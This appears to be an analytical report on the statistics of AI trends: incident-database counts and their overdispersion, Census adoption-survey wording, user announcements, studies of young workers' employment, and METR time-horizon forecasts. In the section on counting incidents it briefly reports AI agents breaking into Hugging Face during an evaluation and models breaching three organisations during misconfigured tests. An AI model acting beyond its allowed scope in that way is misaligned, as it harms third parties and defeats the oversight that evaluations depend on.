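The OECD runs an automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then identify which AI-related events describe actual harm (incidents) and which describe potential harm (hazards). To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar existing records, and a language model checks whether any match.

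AIM records about eleven times as many incidents a month as AIID. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford University's HAI institute, gives 362 incidents in AIID for all of 2025 and a six-month average of 326 a month for AIM.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) uses AIID, AIM and a third repository, AIAAIC, to compile 1,331 incidents involving children. It warns that one product can generate many incidents and that repositories may record related events separately.

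### What the yearly totals show

AIID's annual total rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI describes a "consistent and sharp increase" in both databases. TIME reported that incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the same AIID figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm".

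The total rose 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a steady rate that doubles it about every 19 months. The yearly increase rose from 84 incidents to 129, but this isn't evidence of acceleration, because the yearly increase gets larger in any series that grows at a constant percentage rate.

The usual starting point for testing such growth is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a year with 300 expected incidents typically misses by √300, or about 17. To compare two years, divide the difference by its standard error:

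$$z=\frac{n_2-n_1}{\sqrt{c\,(n_1+n_2)}}$$

Here *c* is the ratio of the variance to the mean, which is 1 for a Poisson process. With *c* = 1, *z* for 2023 and 2024 is 84/√382, or 4.3, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If *c* is 10, *z* is only 1.4.

| Comparison | Growth | *z* if Poisson | *z* if variance is ten times Poisson | Value of *c* at which significance is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
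| 2023 to 2024 (older figures) | 56% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 (newest) | 55% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 143% | 9.4 | 3.0 | 23 |

Even with a tenfold variance, the rise over two years is statistically significant, but the rise in each single year is not. At that variance, the 95% interval for growth in 2025 runs from −8% to 161%.

### Why incidents are not Poisson events

Variance above the Poisson level is called overdispersion, and incident counts have at least two sources of it. The first is clustering. If each underlying cause produces *K* records, the ratio of variance to mean is the average of *K*² divided by the average of *K*. For example, if 19 of every 20 causes produce one record each and the other produces 20, the ratio is about 10.7, and about half of all records come from the clusters of 20.

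The second source is a change in the underlying rate, for example because journalists become more interested in AI. The standard model for this is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a term to the Poisson variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(n)=\mu+\alpha\mu^2$$

Here μ is the expected count, and √α is the typical fractional variation in the incident rate. With 300 expected incidents, 17% variation in the rate makes the variance of the count ten times the Poisson value.

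Such swings matter more because media attention is serially correlated. If the rate swings by 30% independently each month, most of the variation cancels over the year, and the variance of a yearly count of 300 is about 3.3 times Poisson. If a 30% swing lasts all year, the variance is 28 times Poisson.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured overdispersion in two groups of AIID incidents. For 75 incidents involving automated vehicles, the variance of the monthly counts was 1.2 times the mean. For 296 deepfake incidents, it was 1.85 times what the paper's Poisson model expected. The paper also gives overdispersion factors of 12 to 14, apparently for counts by the date of each report, where one widely covered event adds many reports at once.

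At a ratio of 1.85, AIID's growth in both 2024 and 2025 would still be significant. But monthly scatter around a fitted trend doesn't capture swings in attention that last for years, because the trend includes them. *c* for yearly totals is therefore probably higher than the monthly figures, though nobody has enough years of data to estimate it.

Collecting more incidents would not solve the problem. If all incidents share a yearly swing of 17%, growth of 55% would be at most 1.8 standard errors from zero, even with millions of records.

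Three yearly totals also provide very little evidence about acceleration. Even if Poisson noise were the only noise in the counts, growth in 2025 could have been anywhere from about 13% to 114% without differing significantly from growth in 2024.

### Late reports and changes in collection

Many incidents reach a database long after they happen, so counts for the most recent months are too low. The average delay for the vehicle incidents was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve to them with a median of about 17 days but a very long tail, which implies that about 18% of reports arrive more than six months after the incident.

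If all incidents had those delays, a count on 31 December would include about 77% of that year's incidents and 91% of the previous year's. A constant number of incidents would look like a fall of 15%, and true growth of 55% would look like 33%. The effect is much smaller for deepfakes, where the median delay since 2021 is one day and the average is 17 days.

Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by dividing each recent count by the share of reports expected to have arrived by then, a method called nowcasting. The correction is largest and least reliable for the most recent counts. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month of deepfake incidents by up to five. At a factor of five, three reported incidents would become 15, with a standard error of about 9 from Poisson noise alone.

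Delays also change over time. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often entered the database several years late, so analysts can't apply today's delay to older data. Comparing totals of the same age, such as each year's count as it stood the following April, avoids most of the problem. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's totals for past years keep changing, so the date of a count matters as much as the year it covers.

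Changes in collection usually push the other way, making recent years look worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel of six stages: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's role, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. The pass rates multiply, so if 60% of harms passed each stage, about 4.7% would reach the database, and if 65% did, about 7.5% would. That five-point improvement at each stage would raise the count by 62%, more than AIID's growth in either year, with no increase in harm.

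AIM's collection method changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is reclassifying earlier records with the new method, and until it finishes, a rise in incident counts across that date may partly reflect the change in method. AIM also stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a long-running story can be counted as several incidents.

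A later paper, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of coverage. Shares don't depend on the total number of articles collected, but they add up to 100%, so a surge of deepfake stories would lower the share of privacy stories even if privacy incidents had not fallen.

### The missing denominator

A rise in AI incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous or that people use it more. If use doubled in a year while incidents rose 55%, incidents per use would fall by about 22%. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or tasks completed, and no such measure exists for most AI systems.

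Automated vehicles are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage and every collision. From December 2020 to November 2024, these vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, and AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents. Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, and a Poisson interval around it runs from about 1.2 to 2.3. That range includes the human drivers' rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but Abraham and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, because AIID's incidents include near-misses and events outside California.

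They also found that the incident rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month while the raw counts stayed flat, and suggested that growing deployment, not growing risk, drives the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the p-value for the decline was 0.27, which implies a 95% interval for the four-year change from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles to a rise of about 0.9. Even with a good denominator, 39 incidents are too few to show which way the rate is moving.

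California's collision reports also offer a rare check on how well media-based counts track actual events. The correlation between AIID's monthly vehicle incidents and the state's collision reports was 0.12, which is not statistically significant, even after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months. Some of the mismatch arises because AIID's vehicle incidents include those involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and those in other states. But after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to nearly zero, while AIID's incident count rose slightly because of the press coverage.

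When mileage or a similar measure of use is unavailable, analysts need a substitute. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest level in the data, but risk relative to tool popularity was close to its historical average. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the tools' popularity had grown faster than their actual use.

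Any use-based rate built on AIID is also vulnerable to changes in reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares incidents with AI use, points out that public attention to AI tends to rise with use and brings in more reports, creating a spurious link between incidents and use. But as AI becomes routine, reporters may ignore incidents that would once have made the news.

Surveys don't depend on news coverage, and their results are more mixed. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, while AIID's total rose by 55%. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may therefore be concentrating in the same fraction of firms, though this comparison is based on only 8% of the sample.

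A count without a denominator can still show that a kind of harm occurs, roughly when it first came to public notice, and a minimum number of cases. The true number may be much higher. California's records contain 793 vehicle collisions, while AIID had only 75 vehicle incidents from all places since 2014. Even the minimum is uncertain, because AIID records documented allegations and does not verify them all. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

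### What counts as one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. This is one incident if each event is counted once, but METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which could be counted as one incident or three.

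The choice of what counts as one incident can change the totals by more than the trend does. Counting each agent in the Hugging Face breach separately would add nearly twice AIID's total for 2025. AIID's rules exclude that, but they leave room for judgement in cases like Anthropic's disclosure. According to Atherton and McGregor, editors may record a coordinated campaign as one incident, record its parts separately if they have independently useful details such as different victims or dates, or do both. Anthropic's disclosure could therefore produce one, three or four records.

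The guide's second version, dated 1 October 2026, clarifies that a campaign and its parts can have separate records. If one event in ten were a campaign with three separately documented parts, and editors moved from one record to four for each such campaign, the yearly count would rise by 30% even if the events themselves did not change. That rise would be more than half of AIID's reported growth for 2025.

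The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated the vehicle incidents by when they happened, a negative binomial model estimated an increase of about 12% a year from 2014 to 2025, with an interval of roughly 3% to 22%. When they counted by report date, the trend was down. Early fatal crashes attracted many articles, while later and more frequent incidents attracted fewer, which would explain the difference.

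## Trends in adoption, revenue and employment

Incident counts do not account for how much people use AI. For American businesses, the best official measure of use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has asked firms about AI since 2023. Unlike company announcements of users and revenue, it has a large sample, a fixed timetable and published standard errors.

### How the Census survey works

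For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each panel once every 12 weeks. Participation is voluntary. The Bureau replaces the whole sample every year.

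The standard errors come from a jackknife, which leaves out one of ten groups of firms at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. With only ten groups, the standard error is itself uncertain by about a quarter, but it is still small. If only a tenth of a panel replied, a 20% share estimated from 20,000 answers would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, before any increase from weighting.

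Neighbouring waves cover different firms, so their sampling errors are nearly independent. The same firms return six waves later, and a panel that happens to contain too many AI users will probably contain too many each time. Between 17 November 2025 and 26 July 2026, each panel was surveyed three times in 18 waves. If a panel's errors had a correlation of 0.8 between any two of those surveys, the average of the 18 waves would be about as precise as the average of seven waves of entirely new firms. The standard error of the slope, however, would be about a third smaller than with new firms every time, because comparing a panel with itself cancels part of its error.

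The jackknife can't detect errors that all the waves share. For example, the 2025–26 sample comes from a 2023 business register, so it misses firms founded since then. If new firms use AI more than old ones, the estimate from every wave is too low.

Replacing a survey's sample can also look like a change in the pace of adoption. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg searched the answers to the survey's original question for a break and found that the fitted trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the date was chosen using the data. The timing is another reason for caution, because the Bureau's third yearly sample started on 12 August 2024 and its first wave ended on 25 August. If the new sample contained slightly more AI users, the series would jump, and fitting two connected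 lines to it would show the jump as a steeper trend. Adoption kept climbing for a year afterwards, so a jump could explain only part of the change.

### The change of question in November 2025

Until autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as marketing or accounting. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. The think tank EIG reports that 4.6% of firms used AI at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, then 17.3% under the new wording. By the end of July 2026 the share was 22%.

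Building one long series requires joining the two wordings, and the growth rate depends on how they are joined. The rates below are calculated from those four figures.

| Comparison | Rise | Points a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording only, January 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% | 3.2 | 18 months |
| New wording only, November 2025 to July 2026 | 17.3% to 22% | 6.7 | 24 months |
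| Joined as they stand, September 2025 to July 2026 | 10% to 22% | 14 | 9 months |
| Joined as they stand, January 2024 to July 2026 | 4.6% to 22% | 6.7 | 14 months |
| Old figures multiplied by 1.73 | 8.0% to 22% | 5.4 | 21 months |
| Old figures raised by 7.3 points | 11.9% to 22% | 3.9 | 35 months |

Multiplying assumes that wider use of AI always grew in proportion to its use in production. Adding assumes that a fixed 7.3% of firms used AI only for other purposes, even at the beginning of 2024. Neither assumption can be tested, because no wave included both wordings. The federal shutdown also cancelled the three waves between 6 October and 16 November, so the old question stopped six weeks before the new one began. At Poleg's rate of 4.4 points a year, actual adoption would have risen by about 0.5 points in that gap. Nearly all of the 7.3-point jump therefore comes from the change in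 wording, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also concludes.

The payments company Ramp supports the new wording, but Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed it because it would end the record of growth from 2023 to 2025. Asking half of each panel the old question for a few waves would have preserved that record.

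Even the two rows that each use a single wording can't be compared with each other. Growth in percentage points doubled between them while the doubling time lengthened, so the same figures could support a claim of acceleration or slowdown. The new-wording row is also sensitive to its starting point. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, and starting from that figure instead of 17.3% lengthens the doubling time from 24 to 29 months.

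The 4.7-point rise since November is real, since it is more than ten times the rough standard error above. But according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Most firms are small, so the national rate mainly describes small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The two shares could follow quite different trends.

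July is also the last month that can be compared safely with November, because the 2025–26 sample ended on 26 July 2026. Later waves use a new set of firms, so a rise or fall at that point could come from the change of sample. The latest wave in Poleg's copy of the data, which ended on 23 August, is one of these.

### Announcements of users and revenue

OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in November 2023 and 800 million at the same event in October 2025. By September 2026 the figure was 1.2 billion.

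ChatGPT gained about 30 million weekly users a month in the first period and 36 million in the second, so its absolute growth did not slow. The doubling times calculated from those three figures are 7.7 months and 19 months, however, which looks like a sharp slowdown. The second doubling time is also imprecise because of rounding alone. If the last two figures are correct to the nearest 100 million, it could be anything from 15 to 25 months.

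Adding the milestones between the first and last figures would improve the estimate of ChatGPT's growth rate less than it seems. Most people who use ChatGPT in one month also used it the month before, so the totals may behave much like a random walk, where the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last figures.

The timing of company announcements is a case of informative sampling. If a company reports its user count only when it passes a round number or launches a product, the published series can rise throughout even if users fell in some months, because those months go unreported. The definition of a user can also change, for instance if the company starts counting people who use the product inside another app, and outsiders have no equivalent of the Census wording to check.

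Revenue figures often mix definitions. "Annualised" revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, while a company's annual accounts give the total for the whole year. If a company's revenue grows 10% a month, it grows 3.1-fold a year, but comparing its total for one calendar year with its annualised revenue at the end of the next gives fivefold growth. Some recent revenue figures for AI companies also come from unnamed sources, so readers can't find out which month or definition they refer to.

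### Placebo laws and false effects

Studies of AI and jobs usually make a claim about two trends at once. They compare the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect}=\left(y^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{after}}-y^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(y^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}}-y^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

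Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, but it does not remove serial correlation. If an industry has a downturn that starts near the "after" date and lasts for years, each month of it looks like further evidence of an effect, although there was only one shock.

In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) measured how often the method finds effects that don't exist. They took survey data on women's wages by US state, invented laws that started in randomly chosen states and years, and estimated each law's effect with ordinary least squares. A 5% test should have found a significant effect for about 5% of these laws, but it found one for up to 45%. A 45% rate means that the usual standard errors were too small by a factor of about 2.6.

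The simplest remedy is to average each state's data into one "before" value and one "after" value, which removes the repeated observations that made the standard errors too small. In tests by Bertrand and colleagues, this worked well even with few states, and standard errors that allow any pattern of correlation within a state worked well with a moderate number. For samples of any size, they also recommend estimating the effects of many invented "placebo" laws and checking whether the real estimate is extreme among them.

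### The 19% gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers, and sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most susceptible groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most susceptible groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

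That 19% is a raw comparison and has no confidence interval. The accompanying regression uses one observation per occupation, the change in employment over the whole period. This is essentially the averaging remedy, so the regression does not treat the 43 months since the baseline as 43 pieces of evidence. The estimate for the most exposed group relative to the least exposed is −17.9 points, with a standard error of 3.6 and an interval from about −25 to −11. Allowing for correlation within about 90 families of related occupations barely changed the standard errors. Older workers serve as a placebo group, and for every age group above 25 the same comparison gave a difference within about 1.5 standard errors of zero.

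Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but that doesn't establish that AI caused it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their estimates descriptive. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to −9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3. They point out that AI may act through education, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, or that education may be a proxy for an unrelated shock to graduates. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

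Employment of young workers in the most exposed group was already falling relative to the least exposed before November 2022, which complicates the claim that something changed then. This relative employment rose about 13 points during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. It had lost all of that gain by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points more. Both declines were roughly 5 points a year, so the series has no obvious bend when ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a rebound from the pandemic should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued past it. That is a reasonable argument for some lasting cause, though it doesn't identify AI as the cause or show when it began.

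Testing whether the gap is widening also requires a consistent definition of the gap. In 2025 the headline figures were 13% and then 16%, from regressions that adjust for shocks to each firm. The new headline figure, 19%, is the raw comparison, which would have been 15% in the data to July 2025. Going from 13% to 19% would therefore exaggerate the increase by half. The firm-adjusted estimate has also become less certain. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the decline for the most exposed group has gone from 11.7 log points (p = 0.02) to 5.3 (p = 0.26), partly because the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. The estimate for the second most exposed group has held up.

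ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies like this one may credit AI with the effects of working from home. Remote work makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people. It also affects largely the same occupations as AI, and the rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of new hires in four countries was already about 5 points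 below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of hires when modelled separately, but AI lost most of its effect when both were included, while remote work kept its effect. They also found that firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired fewer juniors. They stress that their results cover relative hiring only up to 2025 and do not rule out strong effects of AI.

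Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on the ADP data and got the opposite result. The table gives the percentage-point change in the junior share of hires by 2025 for an occupation two standard deviations more exposed.

| | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, entered alone | about −5 | −2.1 |
| Remote work, entered alone | about −5 | −0.6 |
| AI, entered with remote work | much smaller, often not significant | −3.0 |
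| Remote work, entered with AI | similar to the effect alone | +1.2 |

The correlation of 0.77 between the two measures makes their effects hard to separate. Only occupations that are high on one measure and low on the other help distinguish the effects, so both standard errors are about 1.6 times what they would be if the measures were uncorrelated. The datasets also define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler use the position and work history on online résumés, while the ADP version uses age.

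The ADP estimates are relative to 2019, and the joint estimate for AI exposure in 2018 is −1.2 points, which is statistically significant and nearly as large as the −1.3 for 2022. Generative AI can't have affected hiring in 2018, so that estimate works like one of the placebo laws and suggests that differences of about a point can arise without AI. The estimate for 2025 is two and a half times as large as the one for 2018.

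Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced by Lambert and Schindler's paper because its measures of remote work are very indirect and its measures of AI are even weaker. The objection applies less to their test of advertised remote jobs, but it applies equally to the ADP study, which measures how exposed each occupation is to AI and does not record which firms use it.

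## How past extrapolations compared with what happened

Careful researchers studying AI and jobs disagree about correlation, selection and the right comparison. An out-of-sample test avoids some of these disputes. The analyst fits a trend to the data up to some date, extends it, and compares the forecast with what happened later. If half of the outcomes fall outside a forecaster's 95% intervals, the intervals are too narrow, whichever assumption was wrong. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on the scatter around a fitted model turned out too narrow. Epoch AI's expanding-window comparison of growth curves also tests forecasts against later data.

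### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past year for which they had enough data, using only the data up to that year. They took a technology's six most recent yearly costs, averaged the five changes between them, and extended that average rate up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

Many of those forecasts overlap, so their errors are correlated. To allow for that, Farmer and Lafond simulated histories for all 53 technologies, with the same lengths, average rates and noise as the real ones, and made the same forecasts from them. Repeating this many times showed how large the errors should be if the random-walk model is right.

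Errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate Farmer and Lafond's formula predicted. But a random walk with independent steps predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so its intervals were about 1.4 times too narrow. When each step carried over 63% of the previous step's shock, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% figure to fit the errors, so the match is not a fully independent test, but one number had to fit 20 horizons at once.

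Forecast errors shrank as the history used grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, as expected if the underlying rate of progress was steady. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence of bias, with progress slower than forecast.

Applying the result to AI has three problems:

- Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the selection favours trends that continued.
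- A long series produces far more forecasts than a short one. The 79 years of data on American milk account for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts possible without the 20-year limit. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting all technologies equally did not change the results qualitatively.
- The fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 log points a year. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19, so AI is outside the range they tested.

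Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows that intervals with a good track record can still be wide. They used 33 yearly price changes to forecast a price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, compared with 82 cents in 2013. The standard error is about 1.03 log points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 cents to 1.13 dollars. They put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. If they had assumed that the yearly changes were independent, the chance would have been about 1%.

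### Forecasting from production instead of time

Costs might be easier to predict from what drives them than from the passage of time. An experience curve, or Wright's law, assumes that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues repeated the test with experience curves for 51 of the technologies. They gave these forecasts a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly.

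Experience curves, which extrapolate from production, did only slightly better than extrapolation from time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. For transistors, the unexplained yearly noise was 0.240 log points using time and 0.226 using production. For hard disks, it was higher using production (0.364) than using time (0.314).

Their formula for the forecast error explains why. If *X* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

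$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}}X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}}X_i^2}\right)$$

When production grows at a constant rate *r*, the fraction becomes (τ*r*)²/(*mr*²), or τ²/*m*, which is the same term as in the formula for the calendar method. Cumulative production is nearly always smooth because it adds up many years of output, so it usually provides almost no information beyond the date.

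Forecasts of AI capability from training compute have the same limitation. They should beat a simple time trend only when compute growth speeds up or slows down, which is also when a forecaster most needs them. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes forecasts worse, which is a reason to be wary of bends and curves that fit AI data well in hindsight.

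### METR's 2025 trend and the models that followed

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecasts below were calculated retrospectively and are not METR's. They start from that model's 60-minute time horizon on 24 February 2025 and extend it at two rates. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
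|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 102 | 153 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 146 | 284 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 185 | 430 | 719 (about 320 to 3,960) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 226 | 609 | at least 960 (510 to 3,300) |

The forecasts that assumed a seven-month doubling time were all too low, and each fell below METR's interval for the model. The error grew from a factor of 1.7 for o3 to more than 4 for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the rate was wrong. The forecasts that assumed a four-month doubling time were also too low, but by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 with no clear trend, as would happen if the rate were right and the starting point too low. Starting from 87 minutes instead of 60 would remove most of the error in the four-month forecasts, and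 87 is well within METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106). The four-month rate also benefits from hindsight, because it came from later fits to many of these same models.

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its fitting method in March, so its estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from a slightly different method than the earlier ones. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the horizon would be 256 minutes, below the four-month forecast but still 75% above the seven-month one.

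The new tasks made little difference to the result for Claude Opus 4.5. METR reports horizons for it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three set-ups. The doubling time between the two models is 115 days with the old suite, 124 days with the old tasks on new software, and 113 days with the new suite. The result for GPT-5 depends much more on which suite is used. On the old suite its horizon was 138 minutes, very close to the forecast from a four-month doubling time starting at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on that suite.

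At the 80% horizon, the result for Claude Opus 4.5 is reversed. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, so by November 2025 it would have grown to 36 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or 71 minutes if it doubled every four. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, below both forecasts and below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 70 minutes, was between the two forecasts for its date (46 and 108 minutes).

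A random-walk interval would have covered the 50% horizons better than the trend's own interval. If time horizons are as noisy, relative to their growth, as transistor costs were, six years of data and a seven-month doubling time would have given a 95% interval of about 52 to 407 minutes for November 2025. That range includes Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. For February 2026, the interval would have been about 57 to 597 minutes, which excludes Opus 4.6's 719 minutes but includes the 431 minutes that METR calculated for the same model using only private tasks.

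METR's interval for the doubling time on the old suite, 162 to 223 days, would have predicted a time horizon of only 140 to 193 minutes for November 2025. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not for the scatter of future models, so it was not suitable for forecasting. METR also calculated it from data that included Claude Opus 4.5.

A miss like this is often hard to see after the trend line is refitted with newer data. In January 2026 METR described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. As with training compute, a recent change barely alters a long-run fit, even when it is large enough to make a forecast wrong by a factor of two.

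### Forecasts by people

Forecasters can take into account information that a fitted line ignores, but in early 2026 several of them also underestimated progress, as the line had. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the median because progress might have sped up.

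Growing from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to 24 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every six months, and reaching 40 hours requires one every four and a half months. Cotra therefore gave only a 20% chance to faster growth than that. About two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, for models since 2024.

In February, after METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Faisal's second-hand report of METR's November update describes tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's first range and well below the revised guess. The tasks have changed and the year was not over, so neither forecast can be judged conclusively.

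Other forecasts of METR's results did better. In December 2025, METR's staff wrote that they would be surprised if further work showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 20 hours or more, although their confidence interval extended that far. A month later, the larger task suite reduced the top of the interval to 12 hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that claimed tenfold growth a year, predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months, reported in November, still equals tenfold growth a year, so the pace had not yet slowed.

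METR has also used extrapolation to judge safety. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an aggressive six-month extrapolation to conclude that further development posed low risk for the threats it considered if trends held, though it could not rule out a break in the trend. METR had measured the model's time horizon at 173 minutes. Even at 89 days per doubling, the fastest rate in METR's January table, the horizon would reach only about 12 hours after six months. Less than five months after the evaluation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so it is uncertain whether its horizon exceeded the extrapolation. METR's risk judgement may also have been right, since it relied on the model's reasoning traces and information from OpenAI as well.

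Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research also seem to have been too low. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

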